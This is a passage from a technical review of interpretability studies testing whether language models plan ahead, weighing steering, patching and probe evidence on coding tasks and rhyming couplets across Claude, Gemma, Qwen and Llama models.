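In the third task, the function takes a list of digits and must return the largest number they can form. The model begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 encodes "sort". When that feature is subtracted, the model instead writes a program that returns the largest single digit.

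### Is an early "1" or "2" a plan?

Subtracting the feature for "2" at the word "find" may have changed the program, but that feature cannot be a plan to use the formula. The task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model's activations at "find" depend only on the words up to that point. They are therefore the same for every task that begins "Write a function to find", including one about tuples whose elements are all divisible by k. It is also unclear which features were subtracted, because an appendix lists them as those for "1", a token that remains in the altered program.

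The "1" in the sorting task is harder to judge. By the time it reaches the word "sorted", the model has read the whole task, including the instruction to use the second value. But the feature is in the first layer, after a single round of attention. It could carry information from the word "second", or it could reflect a loose association between sorting and `x[1]`, which is common in Python programs.

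Asking the model to sort by the first or third value could tell these apart. If the feature is part of a plan, features for "0" or "2" should appear in its place, and swapping them should change which value the program sorts by. Nainani and colleagues report neither this test nor a control with random features. The control matters because they subtracted the features at high strength, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even zeroing random features sometimes does harm.

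The "sort" feature is the most convincing of the three examples. It appears in a middle layer after the model has read the task and written a description of the function, and it represents an operation that the program needs. Subtracting it produced a coherent program with a different approach, which would be less likely if the intervention had merely disrupted the model. However, the planning horizon is very short, because "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits".

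Some features that meet both criteria seem to have little to do with the task. Nainani and colleagues found cases where only one of a feature's top ten tokens appeared later in the program and the others were unrelated. A feature like this may respond to several concepts, and the match with a later token may be a coincidence. A coincidence is more likely with common tokens such as digits and brackets, which appear in most programs.

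### Planning, improvisation and neither

Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model sometimes switched between the two within a program, even from one token to the next. The researchers found no rule that predicts which it will use. It improvised when it completed a rhyming couplet.

The other 36 tasks received neither label. The researchers marked many of them "can't say" because they were ambiguous. In the task about divisible tuples, a feature for "for" met both criteria, but the word was already in the prompt, so the model may only have been attending to it. In another case, subtracting features for "-" removed the minus sign, but the model produced line after line of quotation marks instead of a working program. With so many tasks unlabelled, 13 out of 24 is not a good estimate of how often the model plans.

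The researchers then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about one time in 80. But the planning tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to planning, and the comparison favours the tuned model because the researchers had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve.

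By the same criteria, the base model also plans, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and "-", and wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When Nainani and colleagues subtracted the features for "-", it wrote the correct formula. On the largest-number task, it had features for "max" where the tuned model had features for "sort". They conclude that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses among plans but does not create the ability to plan. This conclusion rests on a few examples, and they analyzed both models with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, which may describe the tuned model less accurately.

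### Longer horizons without causal tests

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports signs of much longer foresight in language models that work as coding agents, editing and testing a program over dozens of steps. Probes on the models' activations did better than chance at predicting the outcomes of edits up to about 25 steps ahead, such as whether the program would pass its tests. But a probe could do this by detecting that the task is difficult or that the agent is doing badly, even if the activations don't represent the future edit.

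An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows that such probes can mislead. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the other animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the original animal did not change. Earlier tokens might have held copies of the choice, but the information the probe found was not enough to determine which animal the model wrote.

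## Planning features in rhyming couplets, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to small open models

A plan for the final word of a rhyming line has to persist much longer than a plan for the noun after "a" or "an". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence of rhyme planning, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have since looked for similar planning in open models, most of them far smaller.

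### Rabbit or habit

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning jointly favouring "rabbit" when the last word was due. But when they traced the circuit back from "rabbit", important parts of it were at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line:

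1. At the end of the first line, the word "it" activates features for its sound.
2. These activate features for words that would complete the rhyme, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break activate other features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of several feed-forward layers. They traced the circuit in an imitation of Haiku, so they tested the circuit by changing features in Haiku itself.

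In one test, researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured the probability that the line would end in a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The researchers also tested the words leading up to the rhyme. The circuit for "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which activate features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku led up to "habit" with different words, which Nainani and colleagues quote as "a powerful habit". The "rabbit" representation causes a later word and shapes the words that lead to it, so it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which they based partly on this study.

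Finally, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while Haiku completed a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The feature determined the ending even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

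This last test is better evidence for forward planning than for backward planning. In some of the published lines, the earlier words clearly prepare for the ending, as "meadow" and "verdant" do for "green", but in others they don't, as in "who tried to be helpful and green", from a couplet about a bot named Claude. The 70 per cent figure covers only the last word, so the evidence that Haiku adapts the rest of the line is limited to examples. Maar and colleagues describe the study as qualitative.

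Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan. They also say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. They use these examples to show that the mechanism exists, not to estimate how often Haiku uses it.

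Haiku is neither small nor trained on next-token prediction alone. Anthropic calls it a "lightweight production model", but it is light only by the standards of commercial models, and Anthropic has not published its parameter count. After next-token training, Anthropic trained it to work as an assistant, and the study examined only the finished model.

The additional training could matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that teacher forcing supplies the correct next word even when a model has failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning on a model's own text, a badly prepared line can lower the reward, which may strengthen planning. Nobody has tested this explanation on rhymes.

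### The same couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They then searched each word before "habit" for features that met both of the planning criteria used in the coding tasks, future-token encoding and precursor influence, and found none.

To see what the model does instead, they examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. They identified two groups among its about 26,000 combinations of feature and position. One responds to sounds such as "et", and the other to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affect the output only when the last word is due, and subtracting them did not change the words before it.

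Their working hypothesis is that the two kinds of cue combine at the end of the line, where "habit" both rhymes with "grab it" and fits the idea of compulsion. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. The line is consistent with improvisation, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't prepare for "habit".

However, the evidence comes from a single couplet. Nainani and colleagues introduce the experiment as covering several couplet tasks, but they report results only for the carrot prompt, and their list of limitations mentions only one poem prompt. A search of one poem could easily have found no planned-word features even in Haiku, where they appeared in only about half of the poems.

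The sparse autoencoders for Gemma also have far fewer features than Haiku's transcoder, about 426,000 in total compared with 30 million, so a feature for a planned word could have been too rare or too specific for them to represent. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemma-2-2B can write this couplet without any plan that is visible in these autoencoders, but weak evidence about how it rhymes in general.

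### Looking back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen ran a much larger search. They had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics so that the models under study could not just recall published couplets. They kept 985 of these first lines and asked each smaller Qwen-3 model to add a second line.

The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time and matched at least the vowel, as in "craze" and "page", about 80 per cent of the time. The smallest models often failed to rhyme. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees", the 4B model wrote "Singing the hush of a summer breeze", while the 0.6B model wrote "The moonlight dances on the water's edge".

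The researchers traced circuits for up to 100 successful rhymes in each model. The larger models share a recognisable circuit, which the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid" illustrates:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. As the line nears its end, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line.
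4. The heads bring features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line.
5. The sound features raise the logits of words that rhyme, and the model writes "laid".
6. End-of-line features then cause it to finish the line.

Circuit tracing holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't show why the heads attend to the first line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by intervening on the features for an approaching line end. When they strengthened these features after only three tokens, all models above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features throughout the second line, these models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. The text remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

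Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line reduced rhyming accuracy similarly. The researchers also found the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line fell most when they suppressed the features for an approaching line end. Redirecting only those heads also lowered rhyming accuracy, but it remained 20 to 30 percentage points higher than after the broader intervention.

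The circuit doesn't require a plan for any particular word, because the model can write most of the line first and then look up the sound it has to match. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model similarly retrieves its goal from the prompt again on every forward pass.

### Steering Qwen-3 towards another rhyme

The sound of the first line could still influence the second line before the model retrieves that sound. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those from a random couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced a perfect rhyme with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time. The 14B model's rate on ordinary couplets was only about 60 per cent.

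Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, because a representation that exists before the second line begins causes the rhyme at its end. But it is a weaker kind of plan than the one in Haiku. The word "rabbit" isn't in the first line of the carrot couplet, so a "rabbit" feature at the line break represents a possible continuation. The sound features in Qwen-3 represent a property of a word the model has already read. Changing them is much like replacing the last word of the first line, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way.

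The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a line sampled at random from the model's token probabilities did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering had no more effect on these words than random sampling did.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model supply it again. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it. But while they continued to steer towards the new sound, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases, even after the words it had written under steering.

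Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and the injected sound is "-ight". A steered line that begins "Stars hung silent in the" could end in either "night" or "shade". This opening differs from the original line but fits either rhyme. Most of the steered lines seem to have been like this.

The model also returned to the original rhyme less often after the steered words than after the original ones, where it did so almost every time. But the researchers had selected couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so a score near 100 per cent with the original words was almost guaranteed. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the original words prepared for their rhyme. The 8B and 14B results slightly favour backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong evidence for it.

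### A few shorter plans

In a small minority of couplets, the larger models' circuits contain features closer to Haiku's "rabbit" features. Hanna and Ameisen call them "say X" features because each promotes a specific word X, whereas most of the rhyming features promote a sound. For example, a "say night" feature is active before the model writes "in the night". Such a plan covers a short phrase instead of a whole line.

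To see whether these features can shape the preceding words, the researchers strengthened them while the models continued fragments of children's stories, where no rhyme was expected. In one story, a girl sees a cat and follows it. When they strengthened the "night" feature, she instead "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream".

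An output counted as a success only if it contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point and had changed in a way that made the word fit. Claude judged coherence, and the researchers checked samples by hand and judged the fit themselves. Even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of outputs met all three conditions. When the steering was too strong, the model inserted the word where it made no sense.

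The success rate rose with model size, mostly because larger models produced the word and adapted the text to it more often. They were not more coherent. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features belong to an emerging mechanism for local planning, but say they are highly uncertain. The experiment shows that strengthening such a feature can produce a fitting phrase, but not that the feature does this at its normal strength when the model writes a couplet.

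### A single effective position in two small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested where steering works in the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, repeating the test done on Haiku. The original version, from April 2026, reported that steering changed the rhyme at only one position, as in Haiku, and called this position the planning site. A July correction says that it is the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and that the line break has no causal effect in these models. The study therefore reproduced the single effective position but not its early location, which made the Haiku result evidence of planning.

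One prompt is a four-line poem that stops just before its last word, ending "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", injected a feature for "around", and moved the intervention through the prompt one token at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million wherever the intervention was applied, except at the last token, where it rose to 46 per cent. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the probability of "that" to 78 per cent.

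When only the rhyme word is left to write, a feature that promotes "around" can directly raise that word's probability. The same would happen in a model that improvises its rhymes, so the result is not evidence that the model planned the word earlier.

These were also among the strongest effects. Jacopin tried 136 combinations of prompt and alternative rhyme with one of the Gemma transcoders. The injected word reached a probability of at least 10 per cent in only nine of them, and stayed below one in a million in 98. The study lists its best single probabilities, 52 per cent for Gemma with a larger transcoder and 78 per cent for Llama, beside Haiku's 70 per cent, and labels all three "steering success". The figures are not comparable, because Haiku's is the share of cases in which the model ended its line with the injected word.

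*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed up the correction in September with more models, transcoders and controls. Even randomly chosen features usually had their greatest effect at the last token, though it was far smaller than the effect of the rhyme features in Gemma and Llama. The peak's location is therefore largely a general consequence of intervening just before the output. The features targeted for suppression were inactive there, so "suppressing" them only pushed the activations in a new direction.

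### A whole line to plan

A model has almost nothing to plan when the prompt lacks only its last word. In the follow-up, Jacopin therefore also ended the prompt at the line break after the third line, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line. He applied the steering at that line break. This setup is much closer to the experiment on Haiku.

The steering strongly affected the first word of the line but usually left the rhyme, its intended target, unchanged. With "around" injected, Gemma began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, which it never did without steering. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

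The number of lines ending with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this count is misleading because all 38 contained the injected word itself. The number that ended with the rhyme without containing that word fell from 17 to zero. Across the four combinations of model and transcoder in this test, the samples were large enough to detect a change of rhyme in about 1 to 6 per cent of lines, so an effect as large as Haiku's would have been obvious.

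The choice of features may explain part of the difference. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a finished line back to its causes, whereas Jacopin searched for features that promote particular words. Injecting "green" at the line break in Haiku typically led to a line ending in "green", but injecting "around" in Gemma produced "around" immediately. Features like Jacopin's seem to represent a word to write now, and a model could hold a plan in other kinds of features.

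Jacopin looked for such a plan without a transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced Gemma's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The next line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

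The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but Gemma made little or no use of it for the rhyme. The replacement left the rhyme word in place, so Gemma could still have retrieved it later, as Qwen-3 does. In Haiku, steering at the line break changed the ending even though "grab it" was still in the prompt, so Gemma probably doesn't rely on a plan at the line break the way Haiku does, at least for poems like these. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

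### Comparing the searches

The table lists what each study found about representations that exist before the model starts the second line of a couplet or the last line of a longer poem.

| Study | Model | Parameters | Tool | Causes the later word? | Shapes the words in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | unpublished | cross-layer transcoder | yes, in 70% of cases | yes, in the published examples |
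| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 2.6 billion | sparse autoencoders | no evidence in one couplet | no evidence in one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, instruction-tuned | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer transcoders | sets the rhyme sound about 40% of the time at 8B and 14B | changes them, but not to fit the new rhyme |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, base | 2.6 billion and about 1 billion | cross-layer transcoders | no, only steering just before the word works | changes the first word, but not to fit the new rhyme |

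These results fit the idea that planning a whole line ahead requires a large model. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in the follow-up. But the studies also used different tools, and the choice of tool strongly affected the results. In the follow-up, the strongest steering effect varied more than a million-fold across transcoders. On Qwen-3 0.6B, replacing a single injected feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability was still below 1 per cent.

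The small models also often fail to rhyme, which leaves fewer successful lines in which to look for a plan. The base version of Gemma-2-2B never rhymed when given a single line, but did so 78 per cent of the time when two earlier lines had established that the poem rhymed. On the poems in the replacement experiment, it rhymed in 28 per cent of lines.

Of these researchers, only Jacopin tested base models on rhymes, so that work bears most directly on what next-token prediction produces without instruction tuning. Jacopin found no plan at the line break, but the models tested can barely do the task. Qwen-3 14B rhymes much better and still seems to work out the rhyme mostly at the end of the line. However, Ma and Rui report that a larger open model, Gemma-3-27B, relies on the rhyme information it stores at the line break.

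## Whether models use the rhyme information they store

Ma and Rui combined probes with activation patching to find out which models use the rhyme information they store at the line break. They tested 14 models: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, four Gemma-3 models with 1 to 27 billion, and four Llama-3 models with 1 to 70 billion. A probe can decode the rhyme at the line break in several models, but replacing the activation there changes the rhyme in only one.

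### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui started with 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They removed the second line of each and had the model under study write a new one. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the new line from the residual stream at a single position and layer, and tested the probes on 200 held-out couplets.

The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but on couplets the probe at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, it also clearly outperformed probes at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme and accuracy on ordinary text always falls with distance. The information about the rhyme is therefore concentrated at the end of the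 first line and doesn't build up gradually as the rhyme approaches.

Ma and Rui compared models by how much more accurate the probe was at the line break than at the first token after it. This gap grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B to 38 in Gemma-3-27B. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in the largest model of each family.

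They conclude that these representations emerge with scale. Some of the growth may simply reflect that small models often fail to rhyme. The probe has to predict the word that the model goes on to write, and if the model ignores the rhyme, even a perfect record of the first line's last word would help little in predicting how the second line will end.

### Replacing the rhyme

Ma and Rui ran the patching experiment on five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. In one pair, the lines end in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". The two words mean much the same, so a change in the rhyme is probably due to their sound. If patching an activation from the "fear" version into the "fright" version made the second line end in a word like "appear", the patch had redirected the rhyme. For each combination of layer and position, the researchers sampled 20 completions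 per pair, or 100 in total.

Patching a position at one layer affects only what later layers read from it, so comparing layers shows when the network picks up the information. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63 per cent of the rhymes (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78 per cent). The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and later layers then read it mainly from there.

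None of the other models showed this handoff. The table shows the percentage of lines whose rhyme Ma and Rui redirected by patching all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
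| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B show most clearly that decodable information may go unused. In all three, the probe is more accurate at the line break than just after it, yet replacing everything the model computed at the line break almost never changes the rhyme. These models instead rely on the original rhyme word, which the patch leaves in place. They may still use the copy at the line break to some extent, but not enough to override the original.

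Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. To check the result, Ma and Rui steered the largest model in each family with vectors averaged over 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's lines across layers 30 to 40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. So the contrast between these three models doesn't depend on the five pairs.

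### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single attention head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They therefore ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46 per cent of the rhymes.

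These heads might also have carried other differences between the two prompts. To isolate the route from the last word, the researchers used path patching, which takes two steps:

1. Run the original prompt with only the activation at the last word replaced, and record what each head then writes at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, but substitute the recorded outputs of the chosen heads.

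Patching the same five heads redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes, which is about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the line break. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching the feed-forward layers at the line break. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on the same five pairs.

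Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B responds to a different rhyme inserted at the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model also uses the rhyme stored there when nobody intervenes. An experiment by Maar and colleagues helps answer this. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could still rhyme well when only one was blocked, but not when both were, which suggests that either source is enough. When the last word was blocked, the line break could presumably still attend to it, since otherwise the model could hardly have rhymed.

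### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues studied rhyme planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They tested both base and instruction-tuned versions, except for Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at a chosen layer and position. The steering vector from one sound to another is

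s = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the original sound).

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. For each model, they report results for the layer and position where steering worked best, so these are best-case results. They tested 20 new first lines for each sound and generated 50 completions of each line.

With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the natural one without steering. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. But when Jacopin tried similar steering vectors on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, they failed for all 20 rhyme groups tested.

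All 23 models could be steered at the last word, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results, which did not include Gemma 2. Size alone doesn't explain the handoff, because Gemma-2-9B has it while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not.

Steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of both Gemma models. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to store a rhyme at the line break and use it later, without instruction tuning.

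Features from sparse autoencoders fit this pattern. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after such a word. It is not active at the end of the second line, where there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the words but shows no special activity at the line break.

### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

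Redirecting the last word shows only that the model uses the rhyme sound by the time it produces that word. For backward planning, the sound must also influence earlier words in the line. In one example, the first line ends in "sturdy, reddish brick", and Gemma-2-9B continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards words like "rain", the ending became "enduring sun and rain". The steering also changed "every" to "sun and", which leads naturally to the new rhyme.

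They measured such changes in two ways. The simpler one compares the model's probabilities for each token of the second line with and without steering, and records how often the most likely token changes and how early in the line it first does. The most likely token generally changed more often in larger and instruction-tuned models. These changes show that the end of the first line influences the second, but the new words may not fit the new rhyme.

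The other measure tests whether models use the rhyme information they store. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model generate that word again. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line could favour a particular sound. All the models produced the intended sound more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other sounds appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

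Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 and found no strong evidence of backward planning. The two results may be compatible, because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which still supplied a rhyme and could have outweighed a weak preference created by the second line. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive.

But a model could pass this test without planning. If the first line ends in "boat", the second may be about the sea, and that topic makes "float" more likely. Steering partly controls for this because the first line stays the same, but a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. A model could also generate the second line without planning a rhyme, then end it when a rhyming word happened to fit. The preceding words would then lead to the rhyme even though the model had not chosen them for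 it. Maar and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

Their analysis of Gemma-2-9B suggests that any preparation comes late in the second line. Two attention heads account for most of the effect of steering. In four couplets, the researchers left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the shift towards the steered continuation. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affect the output only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. This resembles the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. The continuations in these examples are also short, such as "sun and rain" or "quite sick", so they are evidence of preparation over only a few words.

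### Planning the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to questions. They chose pairs of nouns in which one takes "a" and the other "an", such as "whale" and "elephant", and wrote questions that suggest one noun without naming it. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions, and they added it near the end of a new question.

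In all 23 models, steering made the other noun and its matching article more likely. It worked fairly well on questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced it much less often than a question about it did. The researchers suspect that the model then represents the answer at several positions, so changing it at one position is not enough.

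The change of article is evidence of backward planning only if the planned noun causes it. Since the two nouns in a pair always take different articles, the steering vector might also favour one article directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked for such a direct effect in their experiments by holding all other features fixed, but the question-answering study has no equivalent control.

A smaller experiment was meant to distinguish between the two possibilities. Gemma-3-27B had to complete answers such as "Now there are 3", where the verb depends on a number that comes after it. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53 per cent of cases but never changed the number to 3, so the vector can affect the verb without changing the planned number. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb in about 9 per cent of cases and the number in about the same share.

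The best evidence for planning comes from one question, about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering vector must have changed the number as well as the verb, at least for this question. But there were only ten test questions for each answer, so this one could account for almost all of the verb changes to "is".

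### A sound or a particular word

A model could prepare for a rhyme sound without having chosen a word. To test whether models plan a specific word, Maar and colleagues steered them at the line break towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. On the one test prompt they document, this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between different rhyme sounds worked better. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a particular word may require a larger model.

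A newer method has found such a plan in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, because their activations are not yet in the format that the output matrix expects. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first translate the activation with a matrix that they call the Jacobian lens:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

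The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at position t′, where t′ is t or later. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying the output matrix to J(ℓ)h gives a list of words that the activation h tends to make the model produce, at position t or later.

The researchers tested the lens on poems by reading activations at the end of the first line. It recovered the planned rhyme words more reliably than the logit lens. A tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, found almost none of them. A readout designed to predict the next token can therefore miss a later token that the model has planned.

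One couplet begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the components of the activations that represent "fight" and "light", Sonnet ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Both endings rhyme with "night", so the change can't be due to a different rhyme sound. The representation of a particular word affected both the rhyme word and the word before it.

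This is a single example from a large model with extensive further training. The exchange also applied at every position, including the one where Sonnet produced "coming". The example therefore doesn't show that the model relied on a plan stored at the line break. "Light" may have made "morning" more likely simply because the two words are associated. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have similar representations.

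### Is rereading the rhyme word planning?

The two rhyme studies largely agree that changing the activation at the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme in most models, and that changing it at the line break works in very few. From these results, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models "starting from 1B parameters", while Ma and Rui describe nearly all the same kinds of models as conditioning on a word they have already read.

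The difference comes mainly from their definitions. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as requiring only that a representation at an earlier position encode some property of a later word. The sound of "fright" qualifies, because the later word will share it. The last word would also meet Ma and Rui's formal definition of a causally active planning site, since patching it redirects the rhyme. But Ma and Rui look for a new site forming at the line break.

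Where the model stores the rhyme doesn't show whether it is planning. A model could reread "fright" at every step and choose each word to lead towards a suitable rhyme, without storing anything at the line break. A model could also store the rhyme there but use it only to choose the last word. Ma and Rui's patching experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it can't rule out this second possibility for Gemma-3-27B. The prompts they list already include the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not choose those words to suit the rhyme.

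A model that rereads the rhyme word is therefore planning backwards if the word leads it to choose earlier words that make the rhyme fit. A change in the middle of the line isn't enough, because almost any change to the first line could cause one. The test with the first line removed is the best evidence that small models meet this stricter condition, but the alternative explanations leave this uncertain.

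Even if they do, this is a weaker kind of planning than choosing "rabbit" before starting the line, because the model can look up the sound again whenever it needs it, as Qwen-3 seems to do. The claim that planning starts at 1 billion parameters is therefore plausible if planning means preparing a rhyme sound over a few words, but there is no comparable evidence that models of that size choose the rhyme word in advance.

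## What a failed search shows about the model tested and about larger ones

The searches for rhyme planning in Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller Qwen-3 models mostly found none. How strongly this suggests that the models don't plan depends on how likely the methods were to detect a plan if there was one. Researchers can judge that with a positive control, a test of the methods on a system that very probably plans. Networks that play chess or solve puzzles come close to being such systems, because it is hard to do either well without looking ahead.

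### Lookahead in a chess network

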